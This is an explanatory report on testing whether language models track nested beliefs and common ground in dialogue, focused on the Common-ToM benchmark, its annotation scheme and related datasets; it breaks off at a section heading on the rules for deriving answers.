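# Testing whether language models track nested beliefs in a dialogue, and whether their answers are consistent

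## What it means to ask what one speaker thinks another believes

Theory of mind is the ability to work out others' mental states, such as what they believe, want or feel, even when those states differ from one's own. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in children. Researchers now also test for it in language models, which are programs that learn from a large body of text how to produce more. One way is to show the model a conversation, then ask what each speaker believes and what each thinks the other believes.

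*Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) introduced Common-ToM, a set of 7,374 yes-or-no questions about four recorded phone calls. In one call, between two people who know each other well, A asks, "And now are you not smoking?" and B answers, "No. I am smoking." The statement at issue is "B is now not smoking", which follows A's wording. The first-order question is whether A is certain, after B's answer, that the statement is not true. The answer is yes, because B has just denied it. The second-order question is whether B believes that A is certain it is not true. The answer is again yes, because B said so out loud while A was on the line. The third-order question is whether A believes that B believes that A is certain it is not true. The answer is still yes, though the question is harder to follow.

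When A asks, before B has said anything, the answer to each of the same three questions is no. A does not know yet, B can tell that A does not know, and A can tell that B realizes this.

A statement like "B is now not smoking" is a proposition, which can be true or false and which the speakers can believe, doubt or reject. The order of a question is the number of nested "believes" around the proposition. The certainty level is the strength of belief specified in the question, and Common-ToM has three levels: certainly true, possibly true and certainly not true. The level describes the innermost believer's certainty. If A believes that B believes something is possibly true, A is attributing the doubt to B, and may be quite sure that B has it.

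A compact notation helps with the deeper questions. Write p for the proposition and B_A for "A believes that". (The letter B does double duty here: alone it is a speaker, with a subscript it is a belief.) Then:

- B_A p means that A believes p (first order).
- B_A B_B p means that A believes that B believes p (second order).
- B_A B_B B_A p means that A believes that B believes that A believes p (third order).

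"A does not believe that p" means something different from "A believes that not-p." Before B answers, A believes neither that B has stopped smoking nor that B is still smoking. A respondent who confuses not believing something with believing it is false will make mistakes on the turns where a speaker is waiting for a reply.

The speakers alternate in these chains because Common-ToM leaves out questions about what A believes that A believes. In the logic of belief that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker sets out in *Common Ground* (2002), anyone who believes p also believes that they believe it, so the extra layer would test nothing new.

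The classic tests of theory of mind use a false belief, which is a belief that does not match the facts. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone moves it while she is away, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who gives the object's real location fails. As Horton and Brennan explain in *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (2016), the child has to represent what Sally believes and also understand that it differs from what the child knows. If Sally had watched the move, the child could answer correctly just by knowing where the object is.

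A belief about someone else's belief can also be false. For example, B could be right about the smoking but wrongly believe that A already knew about it.

Children typically understand first-order false beliefs at about age four and second-order ones at about eight, according to *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015). Third-order beliefs stay hard for much longer. Young adults in the study averaged 0.74 out of 1.5 on third-order questions about a story of three brothers, where the score included marks for explaining the answer. The 14- and 17-year-olds averaged less than 0.5.

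### Where the counting starts

Anyone comparing studies has to check how each one numbers its levels. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, count the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so a question about what one character thinks is second order in their paper but first order in this report.

Subtracting one from a statement's order does not always give the number of nested beliefs. Street and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored above adults on their sixth-order statements (92.9% against 82.1%, a gap that was not statistically significant). *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the study's statements and finds that the numbering counts every mental-state verb, including verbs that stand side by side instead of one inside another. By that paper's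 count, the statements at levels five and six nest only three or four deep, although subtracting one would give five nested beliefs at level six.

The wording can also make the order seem higher than it is. Valle and colleagues describe first-level thinking as "I think that you think", which mentions the respondent, but they don't count the respondent's own thinking, so their first level is first order here. Their study and the one by Street and colleagues both draw on a psychological test called the Imposing Memory Task, but their level numbers differ by one. Most of the tests that You and colleagues list count nesting depth, as this report does.

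### Two meanings of common ground

People in a conversation rely on common ground, the information they treat as shared between them, which requires more than each of them knowing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now believe it, so the answer to a first-order question, such as whether Barney believes Betty will be in town, is yes. But neither knows that the other was told, so the answer to the second-order question of whether Fred thinks Barney believes it is no. If Betty writes to both men in one message, each knows that the other knows, and her visit is common ground between them.

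Stalnaker starts by defining a proposition as common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without limit. C p means "p is common belief". In this first sense, common ground is a property of the pair of speakers, as being the same height is.

The second sense, which Soubki and colleagues take from cognitive science and use in Common-ToM, belongs to one person. A's common ground is whatever A believes to be mutual between A and B, or B_A C p. B has a separate version, B_B C p. (Stalnaker has this idea as well, under the name "speaker presupposition".)

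Only the second sense allows a speaker to be wrong about what is common belief. Under the first, p either is common belief or is not, and there is no "A's version" that could be wrong. Two speakers can still both be wrong about the world, since it can be common ground between them that Napoleon was Greek, but the first sense cannot represent a mismatch between their versions of the common ground. In Stalnaker's example, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Alice takes it to be common ground that the baby is a boy. Bob knows the baby is a girl, so it is not common belief that the baby is a boy, but it is part of Alice's version and explains why she said "he".

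In Stalnaker's model, a speaker can wrongly think that something is common belief, but cannot miss something that is, because a proposition is common belief only if each person believes that it is. A proposition p is common belief (C p) exactly when A believes that it is (B_A C p) and B believes that it is (B_B C p). The pair's common ground is therefore whatever both speakers take to be common belief.

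There is some evidence that people keep a version for each partner. Horton and Brennan describe an experiment in which pairs of people had to match cards showing abstract shapes without seeing each other's cards. One pair settled on "the bell bottomed jumper" for one of the shapes. When the experimenters gave one of the two a new partner, that speaker replaced the phrase with a longer, more tentative description. When the original pair worked together again, they immediately went back to describing the shape by its bell bottoms. If the speaker had been using the short name simply out of habit, they would have used it with the new partner too.

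Believing that p is common ground commits a speaker to beliefs at every order. Suppose A believes that p is common ground (B_A C p). C p means, in part, that B believes p and that B believes A believes p. So A believes that B believes p (B_A B_B p), and A believes that B believes that A believes p (B_A B_B B_A p). Common-ToM can therefore derive answers to second- and third-order questions from a record of each speaker's beliefs and common ground, without anyone having to judge every nested question separately.

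The inference does not hold in reverse. Suppose Barney sees Betty's message in Fred's inbox. Barney now believes that Fred believes she is coming. But Fred doesn't know about Barney's own email, and Barney has no reason to think that Fred does, so Barney still doesn't believe that Fred believes that Barney believes it. The answer can differ between orders of belief, which is the reason for asking about more than one.

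One objection is that the derivation assumes A draws out the consequences of A's own beliefs, which people often don't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, taken strictly, the same assumption implies that everyone believes the Pythagorean theorem. It also finds the arguments that people actually hold infinitely many levels of nested belief weak. Some theorists stop the definition at three levels, which is as far as Common-ToM goes. Soubki and colleagues don't suppose that people hold every level either. They think people work out a level when they need it, which takes time and can go wrong. That seems enough for a test that stops at third order, but it means the "correct" answer is what a careful speaker would conclude, which may not be what either speaker had in mind during the call.

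### Stories and conversations

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are based on the Sally-Anne test. Someone moves an object, some characters see it happen, and each character keeps believing the last thing they saw or heard about it. You et al. turned this into a program that lists the events, records who had access to each and who knew about that access, and looks up the latest event that bears on the question. A computer can derive the answer even to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", so test writers know the right answers before they write the story.

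On a telephone call, unlike in the stories, nobody leaves the room and both people hear every word. Stalnaker calls an utterance a manifest event: when it happens, it is at once common belief that it has happened, as with a power cut when two people are sitting in the same room. A and B can still disagree about whether a claim made on the call is true, because hearing a claim is not the same as believing it, so the rule for stories does not work here. For "Fred snores" to become common ground when Wilma says it to Betty, both must take it as mutual that Wilma is sincere and that Betty trusts her.

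In conversation, the evidence of what one speaker thinks another believes is how they respond to each other's words. An assertion puts forward a proposition that the listener may accept or correct, while a question leaves it open. Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023) annotated the calls behind Common-ToM. Their paper, *Finding Common Ground*, explains why a question cannot settle common ground even when the person answering already knew the answer. When A asks about smoking, B already has a firm belief but knows that A hasn't heard it yet.

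Acceptance can be hard to see. According to grounding theory, as summarised in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a contribution becomes common ground only once there is enough evidence that the other person has understood and accepted it. On the smoking call, that evidence is A's next remark, which begins "yeah". Often there is less evidence. Someone who says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" usually makes it common ground that they have a sister, without asserting it as news. A listener may also let a mistake pass. If Alice calls a man "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, Bob may go along with it to keep the conversation moving. Stalnaker calls this acceptance without belief, and a transcript will not always distinguish it from acceptance with belief.

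A test written as dialogue does not necessarily include any of this. Soubki and colleagues note that FANToM, which uses conversations written by language models, still follows the general plan of the Sally-Anne stories. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) describes artificial dialogues in which the designers plant a change of belief at a chosen turn, usually between the fourth and the eighth, and then ask what a speaker believed before it. This lets the designers control the answers, but it also means they decide in advance what a change of mind looks like. Soubki and colleagues prefer recorded calls because models can pick up on surface cues in artificial text and appear to understand more than they do. With recorded calls, however, the answer key depends on human judgment.

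Story tests and dialogue tests may not measure quite the same ability. Horton and Brennan doubt that the slow, deliberate reasoning in a false-belief task is necessarily the same as the quick inferences people make while talking. A yes-or-no question about a transcript falls somewhere between the two, because it requires deliberate reasoning about spontaneous talk.

Accuracy alone is a weak measure for these questions because guessing gets about half of them right. Some researchers therefore look at groups of answers. In their survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter score that gives credit for a story only if the model gets every question about it right. They also report the term "illusory" theory of mind, used for models that answer some questions correctly and fail others on the same material. Common-ToM suits this approach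 because it has many questions about each proposition. Some errors can be detected without relying on the annotators' labels. If a model answers yes both when asked whether A is certain that B has stopped smoking and when asked whether A is certain that B has not, at least one answer is wrong.

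## Recording what each speaker believes and how firmly

To grade an answer about what A thinks B believes, researchers must first decide what A and B believed. They can't ask the speakers in old phone recordings. Markowska and colleagues asked trained undergraduates to read the transcripts and label each speaker's beliefs, and Common-ToM takes its correct answers from those labels. Other researchers have people report their own beliefs, or use fixed rules to work out which beliefs a group shares.

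### From a phone call to labels

Markowska and colleagues used four calls from CALLHOME, a collection of 120 unscripted conversations between close friends or relatives. They wanted speakers who could talk about anything they liked, and who knew each other well and so already had some common ground when the call started.

The annotators first list the propositions in each turn. They write one for the main verb of each clause and replace pronouns with names, even where the result sounds clumsy. "I thought I was going to get to see everybody" gives three propositions: A thought A was going to get to see everybody, A was going to get to see everybody, and A got to see everybody. The last is presumably false, so the list can include propositions that nobody asserted.

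The annotators also record some propositions that the speaker doesn't put into words. When A asks a question, they add the proposition that A asked it. When B just says "no", they write out in full what B is denying. The four calls gave 1,295 propositions from 561 utterances. The procedure still misses much of what a listener would pick up. For example, it extracts the proposition that Charles III is now the king from "Now we have a king in England, Charles III", but not the proposition that the previous monarch wasn't a king.

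Next, each speaker gets a belief label for each proposition:

- CT+ means that the speaker is certain it is true.
- PS means that the speaker thinks it is possibly true. Something a speaker merely hopes for gets this label.
- CT- means that the speaker is certain it is false.
- NB means that the speaker expresses no belief about it.

In the last step, the annotators again assign one label per speaker, this time for common ground. JA (just added) means the proposition enters the common ground at this moment. IN (already in) means it entered earlier. For example, if A asks when B sleeps, both already take it for granted that B sleeps. RT (rejected) means one speaker proposed it and the other rejected it. If one speaker is certain of a JA proposition and the other thinks it only possible, it counts as possible in the common ground, though the annotators don't record this.

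RT applies both when the speakers now agree that the proposition is false and when they still disagree about it, and only the belief labels distinguish the two cases. Agreement is far more common. In Soubki and colleagues' breakdown of Common-ToM, 1,746 questions concern a rejected proposition that both speakers are certain is false. Only 72 concern a proposition that is marked as rejected for both speakers while one is certain it is true and the other is certain it is false.

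### The life of Reilly

Markowska and colleagues use an exchange from one call to show how the labels change. A says, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?", meaning a life of ease, and B answers, "No. Not really."

| When | Proposition | A's belief | B's belief | A's common ground | B's common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A asks | A asks B if B has been leading the life of Reilly | CT+ | CT+ | JA | JA |
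| A asks | B has been leading the life of Reilly | PS | CT- | open | open |
| B answers | B has been leading the life of Reilly | CT- | CT- | RT | RT |
| B answers | B has not been leading the life of Reilly | CT+ | CT+ | JA | JA |

The first row is trivial, since both people heard the question. In the second row, A gets PS because A phrases the question as a statement with a rising tone at the end, which the annotators take to mean that A thinks the statement might be true. B gets CT- even though B hasn't spoken yet, because B already knew what kind of life B had been leading and the annotators have read the next line.

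In the second row, B's common ground is still open, even though B knows that the proposition is false and can hear from the question that A thinks it possible. This is because B's version of the common ground contains only what B takes to be mutual. Let q stand for "B has not been leading the life of Reilly". B believes q (B_B q), but for q to be in B's common ground, B must also believe that A believes it (B_B B_A q). B has just heard A ask, so B can be quite sure that A doesn't know yet. Once B says "No. Not really", A knows, B knows that A knows, and both columns can be filled in.

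B's short reply leaves two entries, one for the rejected proposition and one for its denial. The denial becomes common ground for both speakers unless someone disputes it later.

Soubki and colleagues add the label NA for a proposition that has not yet been introduced. It also covers the gap between a question and its answer: when A asks "And now are you not smoking?", the common ground is NA for both speakers until B replies. A's belief in that turn is labeled NB, while A's belief in the Reilly question is labeled PS, probably because "are you not smoking" has the word order of a question and "you've been leading the life of Reilly" that of a statement. Because of this small annotation decision, a model asked whether A believes the proposition is possibly true should answer yes for Reilly and no for smoking.

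### How far the annotators agreed

Four annotators labelled the same material so that Markowska and colleagues could compare them. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the belief and common-ground labels for both speakers, kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 across pairs of annotators. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people, was 0.70 for all four annotators together. By the usual guidelines, anything above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement.

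The low scores all came from pairs that included Annotator 2, which scored between 0.58 and 0.63. The other pairs scored between 0.76 and 0.87. The team used these results to decide which annotators to keep, so the finished labels may be more consistent than the overall figure indicates. However, everyone in this comparison worked from the same ready-made list of propositions. When the annotators wrote their own lists, their similarity scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.56 to 0.84.

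The kappa of 0.70 should also be interpreted in light of the labels' very uneven distribution. CT+ makes up 2,099 of the 2,590 belief entries (81%), and JA makes up 2,030 of the 2,590 common-ground entries (78%). There are only 178 cases of CT-, 184 of PS and 89 of NB. This is partly due to the procedure, which adds a proposition that nobody could doubt for every question, like the one in the first row of the Reilly table.

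Two people who assigned belief labels at random in these proportions would agree about 67% of the time, so a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to agreement on roughly 90% of cases. Every disagreement involves at least one label other than CT+, and those labels make up only a fifth of the total. They are also the labels that make a theory-of-mind question interesting, and they are probably much less reliable than the average. Markowska and colleagues don't report agreement for each label, so it's hard to know by how much.

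The imbalance also makes accuracy a misleading measure of how well a program predicts the labels. The most accurate belief classifier in the 2023 paper, built on a small language model called BERT, got 82% right, but it would have scored about the same by always answering CT+. Soubki and colleagues therefore kept only a tenth of the cases in which both speakers had CT+ and JA.

The method records a separate version of the common ground for each speaker so that it can represent mismatches, but the labels for speakers A and B differ in only 54 of Common-ToM's 7,374 questions. Most of the test's difficulty must therefore come from other cases, such as moments when one speaker has asked a question and the other has not yet answered.

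### Annotators as overhearers

The annotators are overhearers, who follow the conversation without taking part. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) cites experiments from 1989 in which the people talking built up an understanding together, while overhearers only received the result. It also cites a 2007 study of group conversations in which overhearers understood less than the participants, even those who were not being addressed at the time. Phone calls between friends and relatives are hard for an overhearer to understand because so much of what the speakers mean depends on years of shared history.

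Unlike the speakers, the annotators can read ahead. They need to, because B's answer is usually the only evidence of what B believed when A asked the question. This works well for the question about smoking, since B must have known the truth before A asked. It is less reliable for a question like "Do you want to come on Friday?", since B may decide while answering.

Reading ahead also makes it easy to forget how little each speaker knew at the time. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) ran into a similar problem with the HCRC MapTask, a set of 128 recorded conversations in which a giver describes a route and a follower tries to draw it. Each has a map that the other can't see, and about half the landmarks differ between the two maps. For each mention of a landmark, the researchers separately recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which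 one the listener thought the speaker meant.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did the labelling, and a human check of 504 mentions found at least one mistake in 5.6% of them. In one conversation, the giver mistook the finish for the start and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the dialogue, but GPT-5 missed this. Li and colleagues partly blame "omniscient bias", meaning that the model could see both maps and so underestimated how differently things looked to each person.

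Their results also show that speakers can misunderstand each other in ways that aren't visible in the transcript. Suppose the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's map has one. The giver says "go to the parked van", the follower agrees, and each is thinking of a different van. Such misunderstandings made up 1.8% of all mentions, but 12% of those involving a landmark that appeared twice on one map and once on the other. Researchers can find them in the MapTask because they have the maps. An annotator working on a phone call between friends has nothing comparable to check against, and would mark the van as common ground for both speakers.

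*Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about online chats in which one person helps another fix a computer problem. As long as the conversation goes smoothly, an outsider can't tell exactly what the two people take to be shared. This becomes clearer when something goes wrong, for example when a helper who has been recommending the "cd" command discovers that the other person doesn't know how to use it. Even then, annotators found it hard to say where the trouble was. Three computer science students marked such passages in 200 chats, and the overlap score for the exact passages was between 14% and 26% for each pair of students. A looser measure, based only on whether their passages overlapped at all, gave between 44% and 66%.

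Sarkar and colleagues also object to CALLHOME in particular, because its callers have no task to finish and so have less reason to maintain their common ground. That seems a fair reason to study other conversations as well, though the lack of a task also makes the calls closer to how people usually talk.

The labels are also limited to what each speaker believes and what each takes to be mutually believed. Higher-order beliefs have to be inferred from these, which is often possible. For example, if A says that Mary is coming to dinner and B rejects this, the proposition stays out of A's common ground, and it follows that A believes that B doesn't believe it. But Markowska and colleagues say that some higher-order beliefs may not follow from the labels, and they planned to annotate those separately.

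Suppose a mutual friend has told A that B quit smoking, and B hasn't mentioned it to A yet. A and B are both certain that B quit, but this is not in their common ground. B may have no idea that A knows, or the friend may have admitted telling A. The labels are the same in both cases, but the answer to "Does B believe that A believes it?" is no in the first case and yes in the second.

Direct labels for such beliefs are scarce. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested models that read both text and images. Its questions asked only whether the giver's and follower's interpretations matched, so it could use the separate MapTask labels for each as an answer key. *Mind the Gap* (2026) needed labels for what each person thought the other meant, which MapTask doesn't provide. It used GPT-5's predictions, and one of the paper's authors labelled 60 examples for comparison without seeing those predictions.

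### Asking the speakers themselves

An alternative is to ask the speakers what they believe during the dialogue. In *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), pairs of people worked together in the video game Minecraft, each knowing only part of the recipe for the material they had to make. Every 75 seconds the game paused and each player answered three questions. The questions were paired, so that while one player answered "Have you created Blue Wool?", the other answered "Has the other player made Blue Wool until now?" Across 100 games, the answers recorded what players thought at the time, without relying on an overhearer's interpretation or on knowledge of what happened later.

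Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground. Players agreed about what one of them was making only about 12% of the time at the start of a game, and more than 60% by the end. But matching answers are weaker than common ground as Stalnaker defines it, because Fred and Barney's answers about Betty's visit would match too. The pop-ups might also change what they measure, since a player prompted to think about what their partner is doing may then ask about it.

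Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, used ratings that other researchers had already collected, and asked whether language models could predict them from the conversation. They were interested in how sure people are, so they wanted probabilities in place of labels. Their material came from three collections:

- CaSiNo contains negotiations over camping supplies. Afterwards, each person rated their satisfaction with the deal from 1 to 5.
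- CANDOR contains video calls between strangers. In private exit interviews, each person rated on a 7-point scale how much they liked the other, and how much they thought the other liked them.
- MultiWOZ contains conversations in which one person plays a booking service and another a customer. The satisfaction ratings come from crowd-workers who read the conversation, so they are not self-reports.

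To turn a rating m into a probability, Sicilia and Alikhani compare it with a rating M drawn at random from the whole collection:

P = Pr(m > M)

P is the share of all ratings lower than the speaker's. The paper describes P as the speaker's certainty that they are, for example, more satisfied "than would occur by chance". In one CANDOR example, a speaker's rating of how much they liked their partner converted to a P of 27%, while Llama 3.1 70B predicted 90%.

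This conversion is an ingenious way to get a probability from data that didn't contain one, but it isn't clear that the result is a degree of certainty. If most people in a study choose 6 or 7, someone who chooses 5 gets a low P, even if they are completely sure that they quite like their partner. P seems to measure how strong someone's feeling is compared with other people's, more than how confident they are that a statement is true.

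The study set three tasks. The first-order task was to predict a person's own P, such as how certain B is of liking A. The second-order task, possible only with CANDOR, was to predict how certain A is that B likes A. Sicilia and Alikhani treat this as a belief about a belief, although by a strict count of nested "believes" it is first order, because the inner attitude is liking. The third task concerned what they call false uncertainty, a graded counterpart of false belief. It is the difference P − p, where P comes from A's guess about B's liking and p from B's own rating. If A's guess converts to 70% and B's rating to 40%, A is 30 points too confident.

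The researchers prompted seven models: Llama 3 and Mixtral in two sizes each, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each model received the conversation, reasoned briefly and gave a certainty from 1 to 10. For an eighth, M2-BERT, the researchers trained a separate predictor on the model's internal representation of the text. They scored the predictions by the share of variance explained. Predicting the average for everyone would score 0%, and anything less accurate would score below zero.

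Taken directly, the models' answers were useless, with an average score of −370%. The answers did go up and down slightly with the true values, though, so it helped to fit a straight line from one to the other using 100 examples. The best results after this correction on the first-order task were still low:

| Collection | Source of the ratings | Best model | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
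| MultiWOZ | Crowd-workers | GPT-4o | 6.8% |
| CaSiNo | The speakers | Mixtral 8x22B | 3.9% |
| CANDOR | The speakers | Mixtral 8x7B | 2.3% |

The paper reports this as "up to 7%", although scores on some splits of the data were somewhat higher. Averaging ten answers raised the smaller models' score from 0.4% to 1.0% on CaSiNo and CANDOR, and telling GPT-4o the person's age, sex, race and education raised its score from 2.2% to 3.3%. No model scored above 1.8% on the second-order task. The best method averaged 0.3% on false uncertainty, where the models' predictions clustered around zero, as if A's and B's views were usually the same.

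The highest score came from the only collection in which outsiders supplied the ratings. This may help explain the gap, because a crowd-worker rating a transcript has only the transcript to go on, as does the model. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest other reasons, which may also be right. CANDOR calls are very long, strangers are polite to each other, and negotiators have a motive to hide what they want, while someone booking a hotel has every reason to be clear.

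The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The human result should stay relevant for longer. On CANDOR, people's guesses explained only 2.7% of the variance in how much someone liked their partner. The figure appears to come from the partners' own guesses in the exit interviews. If so, people could barely tell how much someone liked them even after a whole call with that person, and a low score on this task may mean only that the evidence isn't in the conversation.

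### Four labels or a scale

A graded scale can separate someone who is fairly sure from someone who is barely sure, while PS covers everything between certainty and disbelief. Some evidence suggests that the extra detail is useful even when the final answer is yes or no. When Llama 3 8B was asked directly whether both negotiators in a CaSiNo dialogue were satisfied, it was right 60.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65.5% when it instead estimated their certainty out of 10 and the researchers counted anything above 5 as a yes.

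A single scale cannot record NB, however. Someone who has never thought about whether B smokes and someone who has weighed the evidence and found it evenly balanced would both score near the middle. This is a serious problem for a test about conversations, because NB often describes a person who has just asked a question. People also use scales differently. Sicilia and Alikhani found that their straight-line correction improved the human guesses as well as the models', which suggests that one person's 5 can mean the same as another's 6.

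The labels are also easier to justify from a transcript than percentages would be. "No. I am smoking" supports CT-, but it wouldn't help an annotator choose between 95% and 99%. Markowska and colleagues chose coarse labels because they cared more about changes in the common ground than about small differences in how firmly someone believes something. That seems the right choice for yes-or-no questions with three levels of certainty.

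### Working out common ground by rule

A more mechanical approach is to record what each person accepts and have a program work out what they share. Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, using groups of four people and large Lego blocks. Three "directors" each see a picture of one side of the same structure, without knowing which side it is. Only the fourth person, the builder, may touch the blocks. No director can work out the structure alone, so they have to talk.

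The researchers annotated ten video recordings in detail, covering what people said, their gestures and every block that the builder placed. Two annotators also recorded whether each participant currently accepted, doubted or rejected each statement about the blocks, such as that a green block was on top of a red one. Their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81). The program then applied three axioms, which are assumptions it takes for granted:

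- Seeing is believing: people believe what they can see.
- Acting is believing: what people do reveals what they intend.
- Saying is believing: what people say reveals what they believe.

When two or more people accepted the same statement at the same time, the program added it to their common ground. If one of them doubted it, the program took that person off the list of people who shared it, and if one of them rejected it, the program deleted the statement altogether.

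Zhu and colleagues compared the program with Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, and GPT-5-mini, using the full GPT-5 where GPT-5-mini left out part of the output. The models received the annotations, not the video. In some tasks, the models had to give the state of the Lego structure, which the researchers treat as good evidence of what the group had agreed. In another, they had to give the common ground itself, which the researchers compared with the program's version.

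The score is the overlap between two sets of statements, X and Y, calculated as 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|). It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In each cell below, the first number is the average score over turns and the second is the score for the final state. Both numbers cover the nine groups that built the structure correctly.

| Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | GPT-5-mini / GPT-5 | Axioms |
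|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, from the builder's actions | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.38 / 0.16 | not tested |
| Structure, from all annotations | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.37 |
| Common ground, compared with the axioms' version | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 0.36 | (the standard) |

Speech and gestures made the models better at the final structure and worse at individual turns. GPT-5 went from best to worst when it received them, which Zhu and colleagues found surprising. The last row shows that the models' common ground differs from the axioms', but not which is wrong. When the researchers used the axioms' common ground to predict the finished structure, the overlap was only 0.37, lower than both small models achieved, so the axioms are a doubtful standard for judging the models.

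The tenth group never built the structure correctly, and on that recording Qwen and GPT-5 matched the axioms perfectly. The group was so confused that it had hardly any common ground, and the models returned small or empty sets. Their perfect scores show that they could recognize when common ground was missing.

The program's rule also falls short of common ground in the stricter sense, which requires mutual belief. Fred and Barney only accept the same thing. Inferring mutual belief is more reasonable around a table, where everyone can watch the same block being placed, but someone may be looking at their own picture at that moment. "Saying is believing" is a fair assumption for people who are trying to help each other, but it would be a poor one for the CaSiNo negotiators.

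### Choosing between them

The strongest argument for self-reports is that outsiders are often wrong about what someone thinks or feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had six strangers label each of the 729 posts. Agreement between the writers' labels and the strangers' labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Emotions are probably harder to read than whether someone believes that their friend smokes, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to beliefs. But they show that annotators who agree can still be wrong about the person.

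Self-reports have to be collected at the time, though, which rules out existing recordings like CALLHOME. They also quickly become awkward as the order of belief rises. Few people could say on demand whether they believe that their friend believes that they believe something, and the question might prompt a thought they hadn't had. A nested question is about what someone believes, so a sincere report can be the right answer even when the belief is false. In simulated conversations between AI agents, *Mind or Message?* (2026) found that an agent's answer about its partner's belief matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that stated belief was correct only 51.2% of the time.

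Overhearers' labels are fair for a test that gives a model a transcript, because the annotator and the model have roughly the same evidence. Other annotators can also check the labels. Such a test measures whether the model understands what the conversation makes clear, which is useful even though it falls short of identifying what the speakers actually believe. When researchers know the facts of the situation, they can also compare an annotator's record with those facts. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) does this and sorts the differences into false beliefs, omissions and unsupported beliefs.

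Axioms take little effort to apply, give consistent results, and can be extended to any order. But they have to be applied to initial beliefs from one of the other sources, which for the Lego program were annotators' labels. Common-ToM works in much the same way, using human labels for first-order beliefs and rules for higher orders. One wrong label can therefore make several answers wrong, at every order.

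## Writing the questions and working out the right answers

A program generates Common-ToM's questions from a fixed sentence pattern and works out every answer from the labels that Markowska and colleagues' annotators assigned, so nobody judged the answers to the nested questions directly. Anyone with the labels and the rules can derive the answers again, which makes the test easy to audit. Most of the answers are sound, but the doubtful ones tend to come when the two speakers know or believe different things, which is where correct answers matter most in a theory-of-mind test.

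### Choosing the turns and filling in the template

Soubki and colleagues ask about each proposition at its query points, which are the turn where someone introduces it and every later turn where either speaker's belief or common-ground label changes. "B is now not smoking" has two query points. A introduces it with a question at turn 116, and B's reply at turn 117 changes A's belief from NB to CT- and both speakers' common ground from NA to RT. B talks about smoking again at turn 119, but no label changes, so that turn has no questions about the proposition. Common-ToM therefore tests whether a model's answers reflect a change at the turn where it happens, but not whether they still do later in the call.

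Each question opens with "At the time indicated, is it the case that", then gives a chain of one to three believers, a certainty level and the proposition. Because the speakers alternate, the first believer and the order fix the whole chain. That makes six templates:

- A believes
- B believes
- A believes that B believes
- B believes that A believes
- A believes that B believes that A believes
- B believes that A believes that B believes

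Each template takes three certainty levels (certainly true, possibly true, certainly not true), so every query point yields 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 questions. A change in even one label triggers all 18, so some answers may be the same as at the previous query point.

The template can produce awkward double negatives. The proposition about smoking already contains a "not", so the questions at the third certainty level ask whether someone believes it is certainly not true that B is not smoking. A respondent has to untangle the negatives before working out what anyone believes, and some wrong answers may come from that step.

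Both speakers are certain of most propositions in these calls. To keep such propositions from dominating the test, Soubki and colleagues kept only 10% of the cases where both speakers are certain and the proposition has just entered the common ground. The published label counts suggest that they sampled individual questions rather than whole query points, which have 18 questions each. This combination of labels has 1,632 questions, which is not a multiple of 18, while the count for every other combination is. Soubki and colleagues also describe the three orders as only roughly equal in number, and sampling whole query points would have made them exactly equal.

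Without the sampling, Common-ToM would have had about 22,000 questions, nearly three-quarters of them from this one combination. The sampling reduces that share to 22%, but a query point in this group keeps fewer than two of its 18 questions on average, which leaves little to compare when checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. The sampling also reduces the number of near-duplicates, such as the denial that the annotators recorded alongside the rejected proposition in the Reilly exchange.

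The result is 7,374 questions:

| Part | Conversations | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 2,371 | 2,899 | 5,270 |
| Test | 1 | 965 | 1,139 | 2,104 |

Splitting by conversation means a model trained on the first three calls hasn't seen other questions about the propositions in the test. But it also means every test score depends on a single call between two people. Always answering "no" would score 54% on this test.

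### The rules

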